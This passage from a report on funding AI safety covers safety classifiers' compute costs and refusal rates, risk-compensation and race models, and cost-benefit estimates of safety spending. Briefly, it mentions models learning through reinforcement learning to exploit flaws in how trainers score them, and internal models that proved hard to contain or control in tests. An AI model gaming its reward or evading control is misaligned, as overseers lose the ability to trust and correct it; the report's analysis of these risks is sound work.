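| Government testing | Developers train towards hard tests, and testers' techniques spread | Low |
| Incident investigation | Developers learn how to make agents more reliable | Low |
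| DNA screening | Software that predicts what a sequence does could help biological design | Very low |
| Vaccines, respirators and clean air | None | None |

Alignment research is the safety work most likely to speed up capability, as training on human feedback did, and the newest results point the same way. Claude Sonnet 5 came close to matching Anthropic's full safety training with about 2,000 examples, which also suggested a more efficient way to shape a model's behaviour for any purpose. Theory from non-profits hasn't yet influenced companies' largest models, so it can hardly have sped up their development.

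The effect of interpretability on capability is harder to judge. OpenAI's interest in Goodfire suggests that developers expect commercial gains from it, but there is little public evidence of any so far. The software tools could speed up capability more than interpretability does. Developers now use AI to write most of their code, so a better coding agent directly speeds up AI research. A proof checker also provides a rare kind of training signal, an automatic verdict that a model can't change with a persuasive but wrong answer. Installing the patches that these tools produce doesn't advance capability.

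Training programmes rank lower because, on Clay's estimate, few safety fellows end up at frontier developers outside the safety teams.

A funder can't avoid the problem by buying only from the bottom of the table, because air filters and DNA screening do little to stop an AI system from developing aims of its own. But it can choose more carefully among projects near the top. At little expense, it could require applicants to test how a new method changes a model's ordinary abilities as well as its safety, as Silverstein and Ganguli plan to do with their Alignment Project grant.

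## How developers use safety work, and how they respond to it

A developer can ignore a safety method that somebody else paid to invent. Using the method takes computing power and engineers' time, and it may annoy customers. These burdens are called the safety tax. A developer that uses the method may also change its behaviour, for example by releasing its next model sooner because the release now seems less dangerous.

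### Measuring the safety tax

The best-measured examples are classifiers, smaller AI systems that read a conversation and stop the main model from giving dangerous help. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced Anthropic's version, reported that the classifiers increased computing by 23.7 percent. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

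A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a design that needs much less compute. A linear probe checks every exchange using activations that the main model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. Only the most suspicious exchanges, about 5.5 percent of traffic, go to a second, more compute-intensive classifier.

| Design | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
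|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate checks on question and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier for suspicious exchanges | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers still require about 1 percent extra computing. That fits the table, since 3.5 percent of 23.7 is 0.8. The improvement in refusals is less clear. The new rate is far below the 0.38 points in the first paper, but only a little below the 0.073 percent that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the earlier design.

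For a developer that spends $10 billion a year running its models, the tax would fall from $2.37 billion to about $100 million. Part of that saving would come from research Anthropic didn't pay for. The probes build on a method that Yoshua Bengio, who later founded LawZero, and Guillaume Alain published in 2016.

The capability lost to safety measures can rise again as models become more dangerous. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks, so the company launched it with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that blocked questions go to a less capable model, so the customer gets a weaker answer instead of none. Anthropic said at the launch that its safeguards on all topics affected under 5 percent of sessions, but outside testers ran into them more often. *Claude's Benchmark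 Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis got the weaker model on roughly 8 percent of its tasks, and that another tester, Vals AI, said the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts, which cut the number of blocked biology questions by about 85 percent in its tests. The model still won't help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, so it is of little use to a professional drug developer. Anthropic deliberately blocks a margin of probably harmless requests around the harmful ones. Widening this margin, as it did for Fable 5, catches more attacks but also turns away more honest customers.

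Classifiers are little use for open-weight models, because anyone who runs such a model can switch them off. The Chinese company Moonshot therefore tried to make its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot considers Kimi K3.1 Pro its most capable open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training text and practice tasks. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that the model scored 81 percent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a version without these measures.

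Filtering lowered the model's score on the test from 90.5 to 81 percent, doubling its failure rate. The previous model scored 33 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), so filtering removed only about a sixth of the new model's gain. Anyone with the weights can also try to train the missing skills back in.

Moonshot's removal of abilities was a mild form of restraint, because the company tried to preserve the general coding skill that most customers pay for. It said it didn't want to publish weights that would extend what AI can do in cyberattacks. It may also have had a legal motive, since China had proposed a week earlier to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware.

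### When only one developer pays

Suppose a developer earns $100 from customers, spends $50 running its models and $30 on everything else, and keeps $20. A 1 percent rise in running costs would lower its profit to $19.50, while a 23.7 percent rise would lower it to $8.15. If every competitor faced the same increase, they could all raise prices to cover much of it. A developer that pays alone has to accept the lower profit, lose customers by charging more, or drop the safeguard.

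Some developers will accept a large safety tax even if their competitors don't, because they care about the danger or fear a scandal. But competitors' behaviour still matters to them. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to announce any such change.

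Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer with a "safety budget", a limit on how much usefulness it will give up for safety. The developer chooses the methods that remove the most risk for the usefulness lost. If its limit is 3 percent of its computing power and two good methods each use 2 percent, it can adopt only one. If research halves the computing power each method needs, the developer can adopt both.

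This reasonably describes a company that takes the danger seriously but is in a hurry, or one that makes limited concessions to worried staff. It fits less well when a company acts to satisfy regulators or the public, because the company will then prefer whatever satisfies them, which may not be what lowers the risk most. Redwood Research thinks this second situation may be more important. If so, funders should also favour methods that outsiders can check, since a reluctant company might otherwise implement them badly.

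A funder could pay the tax for a developer, but this would rarely be a good use of money. If the tax is 1 percent of running costs, a large developer can easily afford it. If it is 23.7 percent, the bill for one developer in the earlier example is $2.37 billion, more than the $1.7 billion that philanthropists are expected to give to the whole field in 2026. Paying once for research that makes the method cheaper helps every developer that might use it.

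Direct subsidies make more sense for small companies, which could use a free shared classifier much as DNA sellers use SecureDNA. The shared credential suggested for DNA customers could also help AI developers. Anthropic wants to give legitimate biologists wider access, and a credential that every developer accepted would let safeguards hinder those biologists less without weakening them for anyone else.

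### Safer steps, taken faster

What a developer does with the savings affects how much the risk falls. It can spend them on more safety, as in the safety budget example, or use them to go faster. Taking more risk because a protective measure has made each risky act less dangerous is called risk compensation.

Suppose a developer improves its models in steps, each with a small chance of causing a catastrophe. While the chances are small, the risk in a year is roughly:

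annual risk = hazard per step × steps per year

If a developer takes ten steps a year and each step carries a hazard of 0.2 percent, the annual risk is 2 percent. If research halves the hazard to 0.1 percent and the developer speeds up to 15 steps a year, the annual risk falls to 1.5 percent, a cut of 25 percent. At 20 steps a year the risk returns to 2 percent, and at 25 it is 2.5 percent, higher than before the research.

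Total risk matters as well as annual risk. If reaching a very capable and trustworthy AI takes 100 steps at any speed, halving the risk of each step roughly halves the total. Going faster brings the danger forward without changing the total, unless it leaves less time to make later steps safe, which seems likely when safety research takes years and new models come out every few months.

### A model of the race

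The example doesn't explain why a developer would speed up. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, offered an early mathematical account based on competition. In their model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ.
2. It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
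3. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than skimping on safety.

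Consider teams that don't know how capable anyone is, including themselves. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when:

s = μ / (e × n), or s = 1 if this comes to more than 1

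The chance of disaster is 1 − s. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% |
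| Everyone knows everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% |

More enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has more reason to cut corners. This is not a strong argument against publishing government test results, because developers already learn a lot about one another from the products they sell, and in the last column public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

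In the original model, full safety lowers a team's score by 1 point, but this penalty is easy to vary. Setting it to t points has the same effect as replacing μ with μ/t. For two teams with e = 1 and no information, cutting the penalty by a third lowers the chance of disaster from 50 to 25 percent, and halving it removes the risk. Halving the penalty also lowers the chance of disaster from 67 to 33 percent when teams know only their own capability, and from 67 to 42 percent when they know everyone's. A smaller penalty always helps in this model because teams gain less by going without safety.

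The percentages aren't forecasts. Real developers release many AIs rather than one decisive one, and they often disagree about how dangerous those AIs are. The model also leaves out risk compensation, because teams in it can't use better safety to build a more powerful AI.

### When a safer technology becomes tempting

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, adds that possibility. In its model, two states compete for a military or political advantage and gradually learn more about a risky technology. At each stage, a state can wait, use the most powerful version, or use a weaker version that it understands better. Making the powerful version safer lowers the danger if a state was going to use it anyway, but can also lead a more cautious state to start using it.

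A simplified example shows both effects. Suppose a state would lose 100 points in a disaster, and the weaker version has a 1 percent chance of causing one. In a mild rivalry, the powerful version's extra advantage is worth 4 points, so the state uses it only if its chance of disaster is below 5 percent. In a bitter rivalry, the advantage is worth 10 points, so the state uses it whenever that chance is below 11 percent.

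| Danger of the powerful version | Mild rivalry | Bitter rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | Uses the weaker version, 1% risk | Uses the powerful version, 6% risk |
| 4% | Uses the powerful version, 4% risk | Uses the powerful version, 4% risk |
| 0.5% | Uses the powerful version, 0.5% risk | Uses the powerful version, 0.5% risk |

Cutting the danger from 6 to 4 percent quadruples the risk in the mild rivalry but lowers it by a third in the bitter one. The state in the mild rivalry chose sensibly by its own standards, but other countries share the extra danger without the advantage. A large enough improvement helps in both cases. In the full model, safety research is therefore most likely to backfire when the advance is modest and the competitors have so far been careful.

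Trager and several colleagues have also built a related model, which readers can try in the web app described in Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. In this model, companies that already push performance as far as they can have no room to take more risk, so safer methods always help. Companies that hold back may respond to safer methods by holding back less, which can cancel part or all of the safety gain. Modeling Cooperation thinks total risk is very unlikely to rise, because that would require both an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins. It considers it a more realistic concern that a safety breakthrough everyone adopts could leave risk about the same.

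### Cheaper computing for developers

Governments often subsidise computing power for their AI industries, and some of it goes to safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked when such help makes a race safer. Each developer divides its computing between performance, p, and safety, s:

p = B × Xₚ^β and s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of computing used for performance and safety. A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly extra computing improves results. The number s is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

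With identical developers, cheaper computing makes the race safer if θ is less than α/β and more dangerous if θ is greater. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a developer quadruples its computing for both safety and performance. Its performance doubles, and its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(1 − θ). If θ is 0.5, odds of 9 to 1 improve to almost 13 to 1. If θ is 2, they fall to 4.5 to 1, so the chance of disaster rises from 10 to 18 percent even though the developer uses four times as much computing for safety.

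Nobody has measured θ for catastrophic risk. The cost of Fable 5's biology safeguards suggests that θ may be high for misuse, though one product is weak evidence.

Jensen and colleagues also found that a government could make the race as safe as it liked by giving one developer a subsidy so large that no rival could compete, because that developer could then be careful without losing. This works only if the developer's sole reason to build more powerful AI is to win the race. Small subsidies can do harm, even when they go to a developer somewhat more careful than its rivals, because the rivals may cut corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims with computer simulations over a range of values but did not prove them.

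Alphabet plans to spend at least $175 billion on equipment in 2026, so no charity could afford the overwhelming subsidy. A developer that gets free computing power for safety can move an equal amount of its own to performance, so it is safer for ordinary funders to give computing power to researchers who aren't building frontier models.

### Evidence of risk compensation

The best real-world evidence comes from driving and is mixed. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which cancelled the benefit. Later research has mostly found smaller effects. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied state seat belt laws and found that belts saved lives, with no significant evidence that they made drivers careless.

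Other drivers did respond. In the 1980s, researchers in Munich followed taxis with and without anti-lock brakes, which help a driver keep control on slippery roads. Both groups had about the same number of accidents, and observers who didn't know which taxis had the new brakes saw more aggressive driving in the taxis that had them. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit (2007) found that drivers in America's NASCAR racing series also drove more recklessly as their cars became safer.

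A seat belt doesn't help anyone arrive sooner, but better brakes let a taxi driver go faster, and a safer car lets a racing driver take chances that may win the race. AI developers are probably closer to the racing drivers, because they compete hard, know exactly which safeguards they have, and profit from an earlier release.

Nobody has measured risk compensation among AI developers, but some cases are suggestive. Anthropic says the broad biology classifier let it release Fable 5 earlier, by weeks or months, than if it had waited for a more precise one. The faster release, which Anthropic intended, doesn't show that total risk rose. The classifier blocked most biological misuse during that time, and customers in other fields got a useful product. But it did nothing to stop the model from pursuing aims of its own, so the earlier release created more opportunities for that to happen.

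Moonshot's case is harder to interpret. Even after filtering, its new model is far better at hacking than the last one. Filtering reduced the danger if Moonshot would have published the unfiltered model anyway, but increased it if Moonshot would otherwise have kept the weights private. Only Moonshot knows which it would have done, and it may never have had to decide.

These cases give a state or funder a reason to ask developers what they would do without a safeguard before paying for it. Developers might not answer honestly, but a company that has written down its conditions for a release would find it harder to change them later.

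### Public money and companies' own budgets

Developers can also respond to safety spending by cutting their own. If each public dollar leads them to spend d dollars less, it adds only 1 − d dollars to total safety spending. At d = 0.4, a $100 million programme adds $60 million of research.

Studies of ordinary industrial research disagree about how much public funding displaces companies' own spending. Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole (2000) reviewed several decades of work and found that about a third of the studies reported displacement. In one of the worst cases, Scott Wallsten (2000) found that an American grant programme for small businesses displaced the businesses' own research spending dollar for dollar. But Enrico Moretti and colleagues, who looked mainly at military research, found that when governments spent 10 percent more on research in an industry, companies in that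 industry increased their own spending by roughly 5 percent.

None of this research was about safety. If developers underfund safety research, as Trout argues, public grants may have little private money to displace, except where the work helps to sell products. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project is a small sign that public money can attract company money, although OpenAI might have spent the same sum on safety elsewhere.

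Company safety budgets also shrink for reasons other than public funding. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control very capable AI. It dissolved the team ten months later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. Little public money was available then, so it is unlikely to have displaced OpenAI's own spending.

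A company may become careless if it expects the government to bail it out. Trout calls this "charity hazard". Vaccines and cyber defences could have a similar effect if developers expected others to contain any harm their models caused. Nations need vaccines anyway, but this risk is a reason to keep developers liable for the damage. For research grants, a simpler precaution is to make companies match the money and publish what they spend on safety each year, so that a cut would at least be visible.

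### Limits that money cannot buy

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to TNW's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

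Such limits need a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a passage has N words and the model gives the correct ones probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower score. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and it has fallen steadily as developers have trained larger models.

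Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A developer could, for example, make a model slightly worse at predicting old novels and leave its hacking ability untouched. Kaplan also warned that the measure would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. That would be unfortunate, because reinforcement learning is where models learn to exploit flaws in how their trainers score them.

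Safety spending could help with much of this. A state could pay researchers to find a better measure, and a testing institute could check both the models and their safeguards. But stopping at the limit would still require restraint, which poses the same prisoner's dilemma as a one-year delay. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't bind Moonshot or anyone else.

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Both have models far more powerful than those they sell, and some have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and pointed out that keeping a model internal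 doesn't make it safe.

The companies are holding back their most powerful technology, which is when *Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts that a modest improvement in safety would be most hazardous. A safeguard that removed half the danger of one of these models could persuade its developer to release it. If the developer would otherwise have waited for a safeguard that removed nearly all of the danger, the public would be worse off. A funder can pay for the better safeguard but can't make the developer wait for it.

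## How much risk money could remove

Economists who ask how much to spend against catastrophic AI risk often arrive at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Their calculations depend on how much a given cut in the risk is worth and how large a cut the money would buy. They have plenty of evidence on the first question, which depends mainly on how people value their own lives, but very little on the second, which depends on whether the research it funds works and whether developers use it.

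### What a lower risk is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent, and Jones notes that many experts think AI is at least that dangerous over the next decade. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they judge safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

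Jones models a typical person who lives through one period of about ten years. At the end of it, AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The person divides their income between consumption and efforts to lower the risk. AI development goes ahead in either case, so the model compares spending with not spending and never considers a slowdown. The person should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good by improving the chance of survival as it would do through consumption. That happens when:

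s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the chance of extinction, and V is the value of the person's remaining life in years of consumption. The effectiveness of the spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Average consumption is $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. If δ is 1 percent and η is 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent, so the person should spend about 1.8 percent of income on safety.

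The three inputs matter equally, but the evidence for them is very uneven. Economists have spent decades estimating the value of life from what people pay for smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. The risk estimate comes from surveys of experts, who disagree widely. Jones uses a value of η that he simply considers plausible.

### Jones's results

For the full results, Jones assumes that spending can remove only part of the risk and that each further dollar removes less. With g as total spending in years of GDP, the assumption amounts to:

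remaining risk = δ₀ × (1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^g)

The starting risk, δ₀, is 1 percent in the baseline. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of that risk, and spending one year's GDP removes a fraction ξ of the removable part. Both fractions are one half in the baseline, so spending that much would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, a result Jones gives in his later slides.

| Case | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Risk that remains |
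|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| The person also values one future generation | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different inputs. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the right amount is far more than is being spent now.

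In the remaining third of the runs, the best spending was zero. This happens when the following product is below 1:

ξ × years of spending × value of removing all the removable risk

The last term is 0.6 years of income in the baseline, because the removable risk is half a percent and a life ten years from now is worth about 120 years of income. The product is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. It would be best to spend nothing if spending were a fifth as effective, which would lower the product to 0.6, or if the starting risk were 0.1 percent, which would lower it to 0.3.

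#### Why the percentages look too high

The baseline result fails a simple check. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $33,000 per person, and even removing the whole 1 percent risk would be worth only $100,000.

The reason appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of life in years of income, but counts the cost of one year of spending instead of ten. Counting all ten years lowers the product in the zero test from 3 to 0.3, so the best level of spending in the baseline is zero.

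There is still a case for large budgets if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. With a starting risk of 5 percent and the cost counted for all ten years, the model supports spending about 8 percent of GDP a year. Counting the cost for all ten years also reduces the simple formula's result from 1.8 percent of GDP to 0.18 percent, or about $56 billion a year for the United States. That is still more than 30 times what philanthropists expect to commit in 2026.

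*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains a similar result from computer security. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection is never more than about 37 percent of the expected loss. The last weaknesses cost the most to remove, so it makes sense to leave some of them. For a person with a 1 percent chance of losing a life valued at $10 million, the expected loss is $100,000, so the limit is about $37,000 in total.

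The zero results are also somewhat doubtful, because Jones's curve makes the first billion dollars hardly more productive than the thousandth billion, whereas real funders can start with the cheapest and most promising projects. A government could reasonably pay for those even if a programme costing a tenth of GDP would be a waste.

### A cheaper package

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask whether a list of measures would pass the tests that the American government already applies to road safety and pollution rules. The list includes protective equipment, prototype vaccines, sewage monitoring, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They estimate that the measures would together cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the chance of such a catastrophe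 by at least 0.1 percentage points.

1. In a world of 9 billion people, such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, a discount rate of 7 percent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

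The package therefore passes a cost-benefit test under cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. With a more typical value of life and a lower discount rate as well, the benefits exceed 20 times the cost.

At most $10 billion of the $400 billion is for AI safety and governance, so the total doesn't show that the AI part is worth buying. By the same arithmetic, $10 billion is worth spending on that part if it lowers the chance of such a catastrophe by about one in 65,000. Much of the rest doesn't depend on AI. One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost.

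Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave future generations out of the calculation. They doubt that voters would accept an argument that gives enormous weight to people not yet born, which could justify almost any sacrifice today. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* adds a little altruism to Jones's model, using foreign aid budgets to estimate how much people care about strangers. (EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its donations.) This raises the simple formula's result from 1.8 percent of GDP to 4 percent.

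Programmes that are each worth buying alone may not all be worth buying together. *Death and Destruction* (Martin and Pindyck, 2017) describes a society facing five catastrophes, each worth averting on its own. The society may still be right to avert only three, because each programme leaves people poorer and less willing to pay for another. This effect matters for programmes that cost several percent of GDP, but hardly affects a testing institute that costs $84 million a year.

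### Value and price

In a reply to *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a discussion of Jones's paper (an OOM is a factor of ten), one reader compared the $10 million value of a life with the roughly $5,000 at which some charities in poor countries save one. A government deciding whether to give up some consumption needs to know the value of a life, while a donor with a fixed budget should look for the lowest price of saving one. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) makes the same point about headphones, which the author would buy for $6,000 if necessary but can get for under $500.

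The other reader asked how much risk each dollar removes, and worried that spending $100 billion a year could do more harm than spending nothing. People in the field already accuse one another of having made AI more dangerous, and a sudden, large increase in funding could pay for more of the same mistakes. In Jones's model, however, spending can be ineffective but never harmful.

One of the largest figures rests on an even more favourable assumption, that paying makes a good outcome certain. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner estimate that society should pay at least 10 percent of consumption every year for that certainty, even if the danger is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks. This is a reasonable way to measure what safety is worth, but no such guarantee is available.

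*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the American government have insurers price severe AI risks, as it already does with hypothetical terrorist attacks. This could produce better estimates of the damage a catastrophe would cause, but insurers would still have to guess how much a research grant lowers the probability of one.

### Evidence on what the money buys

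Even ordinary research is hard to value. The American government spends nearly $150 billion a year on research and development, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* (2026) reports that estimates of the return vary wildly depending on the method. AI safety grants are harder to value than research whose results can be measured in patents, products and economic growth, because nobody can count the catastrophes that were avoided or observe what would have happened without the grant.

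#### Surveys of experts

The most direct evidence concerns pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 skilled general forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent a year. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the estimate rose to 1.25 percent. With stronger safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders, it fell by about two-thirds, to 0.4 percent.

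That is encouraging, but the package included some restraint, because it required developers to keep the weights of frontier models private. The experts also imagined the measures working, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developers haven't thoroughly tested many biological safeguards. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is also far smaller than the catastrophes in Shulman and Thornley's calculation.

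The experts' record on AI is poor as well. Most of them didn't expect AI to match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that general forecasters predicted the results of the 2025 trial with laboratory novices better than biosecurity or virology specialists did.

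#### Funders' own estimates

NunoSempere collected estimates of the cost of lowering the chance of an existential catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. The work is several years old, but NunoSempere published it only in 2026.

| Source of the estimate | Cost per 0.01 points | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, a research group | $1.6 million to $4 million | An illustration for comparing causes |
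| NunoSempere's lower threshold | About $5.4 million | A bargain that any funder should take |
| NunoSempere's model of AI safety research | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | The average price so far |
| Linch, a forum contributor | $100 million to $1 billion | A gut feeling about available grants |
| NunoSempere's upper threshold | About $3 billion | A price above which a project is probably wasteful |
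| Coefficient Giving, under its old name | $20 billion | A price that would still beat global health grants |

The figures differ so much partly because some estimate what it costs to reduce risk and others estimate what the reduction is worth. But even within the model of AI safety research, the highest estimate is almost 700 times the lowest. The model starts from a guess that the whole field has lowered existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points, then divides by the number of researchers and what they cost.

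If removing 0.01 percentage points of risk costs $1.8 million, the $1.7 billion that philanthropists expect to commit in 2026 would remove more than nine points, which is more than many experts' estimates of the total risk. If it costs $1.25 billion, the same money would remove about 0.014 points. Jones's baseline curve gives only 0.00002 points. The low cost estimates can't hold for large budgets, because the cheapest opportunities run out.

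#### Models of diminishing returns

Returns can diminish because the field runs out of ways to use the money well, as in Chuzeville's scenario for 2028.

The benefits of different measures can also overlap. Shulman and Thornley suppose that a dangerous engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and that such an outbreak has a 10 percent chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. If safer laboratories halved the first chance and early detection halved the second, either measure alone would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk. Both together would remove only 0.75, because safer laboratories would prevent some of the outbreaks that early detection would have contained.

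*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies diminishing returns to a developer's computing power. The developer starts with 50 percent of its computing in capability research, 5 percent in safety and 45 percent serving customers, and needs 18 months to build AI that outperforms top experts. Over that time, it moves enough computing from customers to safety research to reduce the value of customers' services by 11.5 percent. Spread evenly, this would raise safety's share of computing to almost 15 percent, though using more of it early works better. The AI takes no longer to develop, so this is close to spending money on safety, but the developer gives up sales.

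Gan assumes that half of safety learning happens without dedicated computing, while the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing. Nearly tripling that share therefore speeds up learning by only 36 percent. Even so, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if it starts lower. Slowing capability research as well, at the same total cost to customers, lowers that chance by less than one additional percentage point.

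These are large effects for a modest increase in learning. They depend on a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a much more careful approach would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and works backwards to find how productive safety research must be. The model is useful for comparing ways to pay for safety, but its forecast of how much risk the research removes comes from that initial judgement.

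### A worked example

Since none of this evidence supports a precise estimate, the figures below are invented. They describe a generous programme by one state or funder, covering all the measures examined so far, against a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. For each route to catastrophe:

fraction of total risk removed = share × effectiveness × adoption × (1 − offset)

The share is the fraction of total risk that comes from the route. Effectiveness is how much of that risk the measures would remove if everyone who mattered used them. Adoption is the fraction of that protection in place. The offset is the fraction of the gain lost to risk compensation.

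| Route | Share | Effectiveness | Adoption | 1 − offset | Total risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 7.2% |
| Pandemics | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 7.2% |
| Cyberattacks | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.8% |
| All routes | 1.00 | | | | 18.2% |

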